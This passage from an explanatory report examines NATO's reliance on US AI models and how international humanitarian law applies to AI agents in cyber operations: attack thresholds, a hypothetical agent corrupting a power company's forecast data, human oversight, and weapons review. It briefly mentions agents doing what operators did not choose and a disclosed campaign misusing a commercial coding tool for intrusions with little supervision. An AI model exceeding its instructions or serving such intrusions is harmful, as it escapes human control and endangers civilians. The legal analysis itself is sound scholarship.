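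One of its reasons is political. NATO's members had begun to agree on principles for responsible military AI, and Europeans assumed that the American systems they bought would keep following them. In the think tank's view, the second Trump administration has set aside many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy to compete with China. The US government now prioritizes speed and rejects regulatory limits, while European governments put more weight on safety, transparency and accountability. A country that buys its models from the United States might therefore get tools built to rules it did not choose.

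*US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Washington decides which allies may use the models with the strongest cyber abilities, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. A headquarters that planned around such a model could also lose access to it during a disagreement with the American government, perhaps in the middle of a crisis. The German Marshall Fund (2026) observes that many European governments are already weighing the benefits of cooperation against this kind of risk, and increasingly count control over data and digital infrastructure as part of sovereignty.

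Technical standards can also create dependence. At their 2026 summit in Ankara, the allies promised to make new capabilities, including AI models, work together. *NATO's digital arsenal*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, warns that if the common standards rest on American software, allies will have to accept dependence in order to work together.

One argument for using the strongest tools available is that attackers will not wait for Europe to build its own. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, says Daybreak is meant to help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities "before attackers can exploit them". She has a product to promote, but the repairs in Poland show that the benefit is real. ICDS's *The Neo-Prime Time* (2026) argues that countries that successfully adopt new military technology gain an advantage over those that fall behind, although the think tank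 also wants Europe to manage without America. Ukraine, which is under attack now, accepted OpenAI's offer of Daybreak to defend civilian infrastructure. OpenAI says the country's national response team handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025.

Separation also carries risks. GLOBSEC US Foundation's *AI and Allied Defence* identifies the main risk as "unmanaged decoupling", in which NATO and the EU develop incompatible defence AI. Buying European would not remove the need for oversight. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, expects the alliance's advantage to come from integrating AI across its digital systems, but warns that military AI leaves more room for human error and miscalculation.

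The two positions are closer than they appear, because ICDS wants European allies to be able to do without American models, and they could have that ability while still using those models. The most important consideration is how much damage a sudden loss of access would do. The damage to an exercise would be small, since people who have learned to build and supervise agents with one company's models can probably apply much of that skill to another's. It could be serious for the agency that defends NATO's networks every day, unless the agency kept a tested alternative ready.

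Downloadable models are one such alternative. In Sarjakivi and Moilanen's study, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 were the two best performers, and the whole planning system could run on a single computer with no outside connection. Gpt-oss-120b is also American, but the US government cannot switch off a copy that an army has already downloaded. The army would still depend on others for newer versions, and Sarjakivi and Moilanen note that closed models remained ahead on most general tests. A headquarters could use the strongest hosted model in normal times and practise regularly with a local one, much as the centre's trainees planned both with and without AI.

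## How international law applies to AI in cyber operations

The headquarters at Crossed Swords take legal advice because commanders in a cyber operation have to follow international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. States agree that this law applies to cyber operations and autonomous weapons. Most cyber operations harm data or software without breaking anything physical, and states disagree about what the law requires in those cases. The centre has worked on that question longer than it has on AI.

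### The Tallinn Manuals

In 2009 the centre invited a group of lawyers to work out how existing law applies to cyber warfare. Michael Schmitt, an American law professor, directed the project until 2017. The experts wrote numbered rules, which they adopted only by consensus, and added commentary that records their disagreements. The first Tallinn Manual, published in 2013, was mainly about armed conflict. Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017) added law that also applies in peacetime, such as human rights, the law of the sea and the standards for attributing an operation to a state.

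Neither manual is binding. NATO CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual* describes version 2.0 as the views of its authors alone, not those of NATO, the centre or any government. States make international law by signing treaties or by following a practice they accept as legally required. A court or a military lawyer can cite the manual as evidence of what the law is, as they would a respected textbook.

Critics have complained that the experts came mainly from Western states. This was true of the first manual, whose experts nearly all came from NATO members or close partners such as Australia and Sweden. For version 2.0 the organisers added experts from countries including China and Thailand, and the Dutch government invited states from around the world to comment on drafts. Defenders also reply that the experts took part in a personal capacity and set out to record existing law, not to make policy. The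 changes for version 2.0 widened the discussion, but the new experts did not speak for their governments, and the states that commented on drafts did not necessarily agree with the text.

A better remedy is for governments to publish their own views. By the end of 2025, 36 states had done so, according to Biggio and Kastelic's *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute. Seventeen NATO allies had a national position in early 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's summary of a paper from the centre. The centre has encouraged the practice. In 2025 it worked with law scholars at the University of Exeter and the foreign ministries of Estonia and Japan to produce a handbook for governments writing or revising a position, according to the university's *New crucial guidance to empower nations to develop legal positions*.

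In 2021 the centre began a five-year project to produce a third edition of the manual, revising the existing chapters and adding new topics. Lawyers writing about CyCon in September 2026 still used version 2.0 as their reference, and it is unclear when the new edition will appear or whether it will cover AI. Version 2.0 barely covers AI, although its definitions mention that worms and "software agents" can operate autonomously. Liivoja and Väljataga (2021) point out in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* that the experts did not examine the legal consequences of this autonomy. The Lieber Institute is writing a separate manual specifically about AI, the *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*. Its managing director presented some of the work at CyCon 2026, but it is not the centre's project.

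### When a cyber operation is an attack

Many of the rules that protect civilians apply only to attacks. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, counts any "act of violence against the adversary" as an attack, even if the side that commits it is defending itself. Anyone who launches an attack has to observe three principles:

- **Distinction:** they may aim only at military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
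- **Proportionality:** they must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- **Precautions:** they must do what is feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and call off an attack that would break the rules.

Typing commands is not violent in itself, so lawyers look at the effects. Under Rule 92 of Tallinn Manual 2.0, a cyber operation is an attack if one can reasonably expect it to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. The experts all accepted this, but they disagreed about whether lesser effects could also qualify. In his essay on CyCon 2026 for the Lieber Institute, Rain Liivoja lists the possible thresholds from narrowest to broadest. The table combines his list with the national positions that Biggio and Kastelic collected. The match is approximate because governments word their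 positions differently.

| Threshold | What makes a cyber operation an attack | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Expected injury, death or physical damage | All the Tallinn Manual 2.0 experts, as a minimum; Israel; less explicitly Australia, Czechia, Denmark and the UK |
| New parts | A loss of function so serious that somebody has to replace physical components | Most of the Tallinn experts; Ukraine's defence ministry |
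| Disabled function | Any disabling of the target system, even without physical damage | A minority of the Tallinn experts; the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC); France, Austria and others |
| Corrupted data | Corruption or destruction of data, even if the system keeps working | Germany, Pakistan and a number of scholars |

Liivoja also describes a view narrower than all of these, that no cyber operation is an attack because none is violent in itself. Nobody seems to defend this view publicly.

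Biggio and Kastelic found 24 states that mention attack in their positions. They classify six as restrictive, because they require physical harm, and twelve as expansive, because they do not. The other six have not taken a side. The Tallinn experts leaned towards the restrictive view, so the manual is a poor guide to what most of these governments think. Britain and France are on opposite sides, so the dispute does not divide Western states from the rest.

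Even fewer states have said whether data is an "object" that the law protects. Seven hold that it is, two that it isn't, and two want further study. The argument against counting data as an object is that the word ordinarily means something people can see and touch. The ICRC argues from the law's purpose of protecting civilians, and warns of a serious gap if armies may freely delete essential civilian records. Liivoja attributes the dispute to technological change, because the drafters in 1977 could hardly have predicted how valuable data would become. The uncertainty is also a concern outside the West. In *The Applicability of International Humanitarian Law to Cyber Operations*, Kozyulin (2026) of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy writes that the criteria for an attack are not well established.

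Ukraine's position is in an internal Green Paper that its defence ministry has been developing. Colonel Inna Zavorotko, head of the ministry's international law division, describes it in the Lieber Institute's *Cyber Operations in the Multidomain Battlespace* (2026). The ministry accepts physical harm or the need for new parts as sufficient. Zavorotko calls this a middle position between that of the majority of the Tallinn experts and a broader reading, but according to Liivoja, it is the majority's position.

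Zavorotko applies the threshold to the December 2023 operation against Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator. The operation cut off about 24 million subscribers for two days and disabled bank terminals and relays for air-raid alerts. She concludes that it can plausibly count as an attack, but the effects she lists, lost services and money, do not easily support that conclusion. The ministry's threshold would also require evidence that the operator had to replace equipment or that someone was physically harmed. Without that evidence, the operation would be an attack only under a broader threshold.

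### A power company's corrupted forecasts

Suppose two countries are at war, and one country's military cyber unit sends an AI agent into the network of a civilian power company in the other. The company uses a machine-learning model to forecast demand so it knows how much electricity to generate or buy. The agent alters the consumption records the model uses, which makes its forecasts useless. No hardware breaks and the power stays on, but the company loses money until it restores the records from a backup. The unit expected only these effects.

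Under the physical-harm threshold, this is not an attack. It would be one if the unit could foresee blackouts in which patients on ventilators might die, because indirect effects also count. Even Israel, which insists on physical damage, would treat cutting power to a military airfield as an attack if the expected result was a plane crash.

The operation also falls short of the new-parts threshold, since the company can repair everything with a backup.

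The disabled-function threshold is the hardest to apply. The forecasting software and the grid both still run, but France's test is whether the targeted system still provides the service it was installed for. A forecasting system whose forecasts nobody can use arguably does not. A lawyer who treated the whole grid as the target could reach the opposite conclusion.

The operation is an attack under the corrupted-data threshold. It fits Pakistan's position especially well, because Pakistan includes the manipulation of data essential to critical infrastructure. A government that protects only "essential" civilian data would have to decide whether old consumption records qualify. The ICRC's examples include medical, tax and bank records, but nothing closely similar to consumption records.

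If the operation is an attack, the unit must establish whether its target is a military objective. If the records contribute nothing to military action, the principle of distinction forbids the operation, however small the damage. If the company also supplies an arms factory, the records might be a lawful target, provided corrupting them would bring a definite military advantage. The unit would then have to weigh that advantage against the expected civilian harm and take precautions, such as restricting the agent to the relevant records. States that regard data as an object would count damage to other civilian records as part of that harm.

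If the operation isn't an attack, the rules on proportionality and on precautions in attack do not apply. The unit must still take "constant care" to spare civilians, a much vaguer duty. Whether distinction applies is less certain. Article 48 of the Protocol requires armies to direct their "operations", a wider term than attacks, only against military objectives. Biggio and Kastelic accept in their general account that this limits operations short of an attack. But they also consider malware that targets a power grid and deletes data without physical damage, and conclude that, on the restrictive view, distinction would not limit the operation. If this second conclusion is right, the unit could deliberately corrupt the records of a purely civilian company.

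### Autonomous software and human decisions

These answers are the same whether a person or an AI agent altered the records. The agent matters more if it does something its operators did not choose, such as changing records they told it to copy.

The centre's 2021 book on autonomous cyber capabilities deals with such problems. Liivoja edited it with Ann Väljataga, a legal researcher at the centre, and most of the contributors are outside scholars or military lawyers. In their introduction, the editors define autonomy as the ability to do a task without real-time interaction with a human operator. Software can be highly autonomous in one function and not at all in another. Their example is Stuxnet, the malware discovered in 2010 in an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, which needed human help to get in but then manipulated data without further instructions.

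Liivoja and Väljataga do not think the law requires a person to approve every action an autonomous system takes, a requirement that would defeat the purpose of using a fast one. Legal duties fall on people, states and international organisations, so they must be able to comply with those duties while using the software. If the software can make an assessment that the law requires, the operator may let it do so. If it can't, people have to make the assessment beforehand, step in during the operation, or confine the software to an environment where the assessment won't be needed. In every case, a person is answerable for the decision to use the software.

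It is difficult to know which assessments software can make. Maria Tolppa, a researcher in the centre's Law Branch, introduces the CyCon 2026 essays in the Lieber Institute's *New Technologies, Armed Conflict, and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). She argues that AI cannot always determine on its own whether a civilian object has become a military objective, because the answer depends on context. In the power-company case, an agent inside the network might find a factory on the customer list but nothing showing what the factory makes. Tolppa also warns that a human "in the loop" is no safeguard unless that person has the time, information, understanding and authority to reject the system's recommendations.

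Speed makes the law harder to apply. The US Army Cyber Institute and the Netherlands Defence Academy, not the centre, organised an online workshop in November 2025 where this was a main topic. Klaudia Klonowska reports the discussion in the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026). The law asks what a reasonable commander would do in the circumstances, and a commander with less time can take fewer precautions. It may therefore sometimes be reasonable to act on an AI system's output without checking it. But people may also get into the habit of not checking, even when they have time. An army also often chooses how fast to operate, and if it could excuse missing checks by buying a faster system, the duty to take precautions would mean little.

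Opacity is a separate difficulty. Klonowska reports that a commander may be unable to find out whether a tool is reliable, because the available tests are limited. An adversary might also have corrupted the tool's data without anyone noticing. Participants disagreed about whether these problems call for new law. Some thought AI changes the scale of cyber operations but not the kinds of effects they have, so existing law is generally sufficient. Others wanted to revisit that conclusion as the technology develops.

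### Unforeseen effects and legal review

A state that uses autonomous software may be responsible even for actions its operators did not foresee. Liivoja and Väljataga explain that many international obligations do not depend on intent. An agent that spreads by accident into a neutral country's network can still breach that country's sovereignty. A government might plead an honest mistake, but the plea is weaker if it knew that the technology was unpredictable. As with any cyber operation, the greatest obstacle may be proving which state was behind it.

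It is harder to convict an individual of a war crime, because a conviction generally requires intent and knowledge. Someone who releases an unpredictable agent is more likely to have been careless or to have accepted a known risk, and many people may have shaped the agent's behaviour. Jain (2021) discusses this as a "responsibility gap" in the book's chapter *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*. Commanders are criminally liable if they deliberately use software to commit a crime. They can also be liable for crimes by subordinates they failed to control, but it is controversial whether that doctrine could extend to software.

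These difficulties make it more important to check tools before use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. In 2021 Liivoja and Väljataga thought offensive cyber tools were often easier to assess than defensive ones. Armies usually built an offensive tool for a single operation, so lawyers could study its target and likely effects. A defensive system that acts in an adversary's network might have to identify a threat, find its source and choose a response by itself, in peace or in war.

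General-purpose AI agents weaken that contrast, because an operator can give the same agent a new target in a sentence. The workshop discussed an espionage campaign that the American AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state had used the company's commercial coding tool to break into selected organisations and extract data with little human supervision. Nobody had built the tool for those targets, so reviewing it alone would have revealed little about the operation.

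Tolppa recommends reviewing a system as people will actually use it, including its data, its operators, the ways it is likely to fail and its exposure to manipulation. Armies should repeat the review after updates, retraining or a move to a new setting. They need suppliers' help to do this, so purchase contracts should guarantee access to test results, known limitations and update history. The advice is sensible but hard to follow when a model runs on a company's servers, because the company may change the model between the review and the operation.

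Suppliers' engineers also face a legal risk, because civilians lose their protection from attack while they participate directly in hostilities. Some workshop participants thought an engineer working alongside troops would lose this protection only while modifying or retraining a system. Others thought the loss would last as long as the engineer was available to do so, perhaps for the length of the contract. Participants also complained that companies mostly lack expertise in the law of war.

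### A Red Cross emblem for computer systems

The dispute over attacks matters much less for medical systems. Armies must "respect and protect" medical services, which includes not interfering with their work. D'Cunha and Vignati, a legal and a technical adviser at the ICRC, therefore conclude that deleting or encrypting patient data is illegal, whichever side is right about attacks and data. They cite Rule 132 of Tallinn Manual 2.0.

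An attacker inside a hospital's network cannot see the red cross on the roof, which marks the building as legally protected. Since 2020 the ICRC has led work on a digital emblem, a machine-readable sign that a computer system has the same protection. The ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* names the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM) as the design that best met its requirements. According to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*, the ICRC developed the prototype with the technical university ETH Zurich, and the prototype uses a cryptographic signature. The signature lets software check who issued an emblem and whether anyone has altered it.

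Linker (2026), the emblem's lead designer, explains in *The Digital Emblem* that its most important users are people who want to attack computer systems. They have to trust the emblem, so it must be hard to fake. They must also be able to check it without revealing their presence, a requirement that *ADEM* (2023) calls "covert inspection", because they would not look if every check alerted the defenders. The ICRC also wants a decentralised system, in which no international body approves each use. Hospitals and the authorities responsible for them could switch the emblem off if displaying it became dangerous.

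Software can read the emblem, so an army could require an autonomous agent to check for one before acting on a system. This is much simpler than judging whether a civilian object has become a military objective. But a missing emblem would not prove that a system was a lawful target.

The designers first tested the prototype with NATO at Crossed Swords 2025. Dall and Hladky list "use of" the emblem among the exercise's applied research, on a slide that also names freedom of movement and freedom of action as military concerns. They do not explicitly connect the emblem to these concerns, though an emblem that slowed or exposed attackers would restrict both freedoms. Neither they nor Linker reports any results, such as whether attackers found the emblems, recognised fakes or remained undetected while checking.

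In July 2026 the ICRC began a second, multi-year phase of developing the digital emblem. States would then have to add the emblem to the law, either by amending a technical annex to Additional Protocol I or by negotiating a new protocol, which would take longer. The emblem might help unscrupulous attackers find hospitals. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, told Swissinfo that people might have had the same fear about marked ambulances in 1864, but that the emblem made them safer. The precedent is encouraging, although an attacker can search for digital emblems around the world far more easily than an army can search for ambulances.

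The emblem would also leave a lot of health data unmarked. It would show where existing law already applies without adding any protection, and that law restricts the red cross to recognised medical personnel and units and to certain humanitarian organisations. Not every clinic or aid group qualifies. An insurance company with millions of medical records would not be a medical unit, so the protection of its records would depend on the unsettled law about data. Liivoja sees a dilemma for the project's supporters, who might lose backing if they are clear about these limits now but would cause confusion and disappointment later if they aren't.
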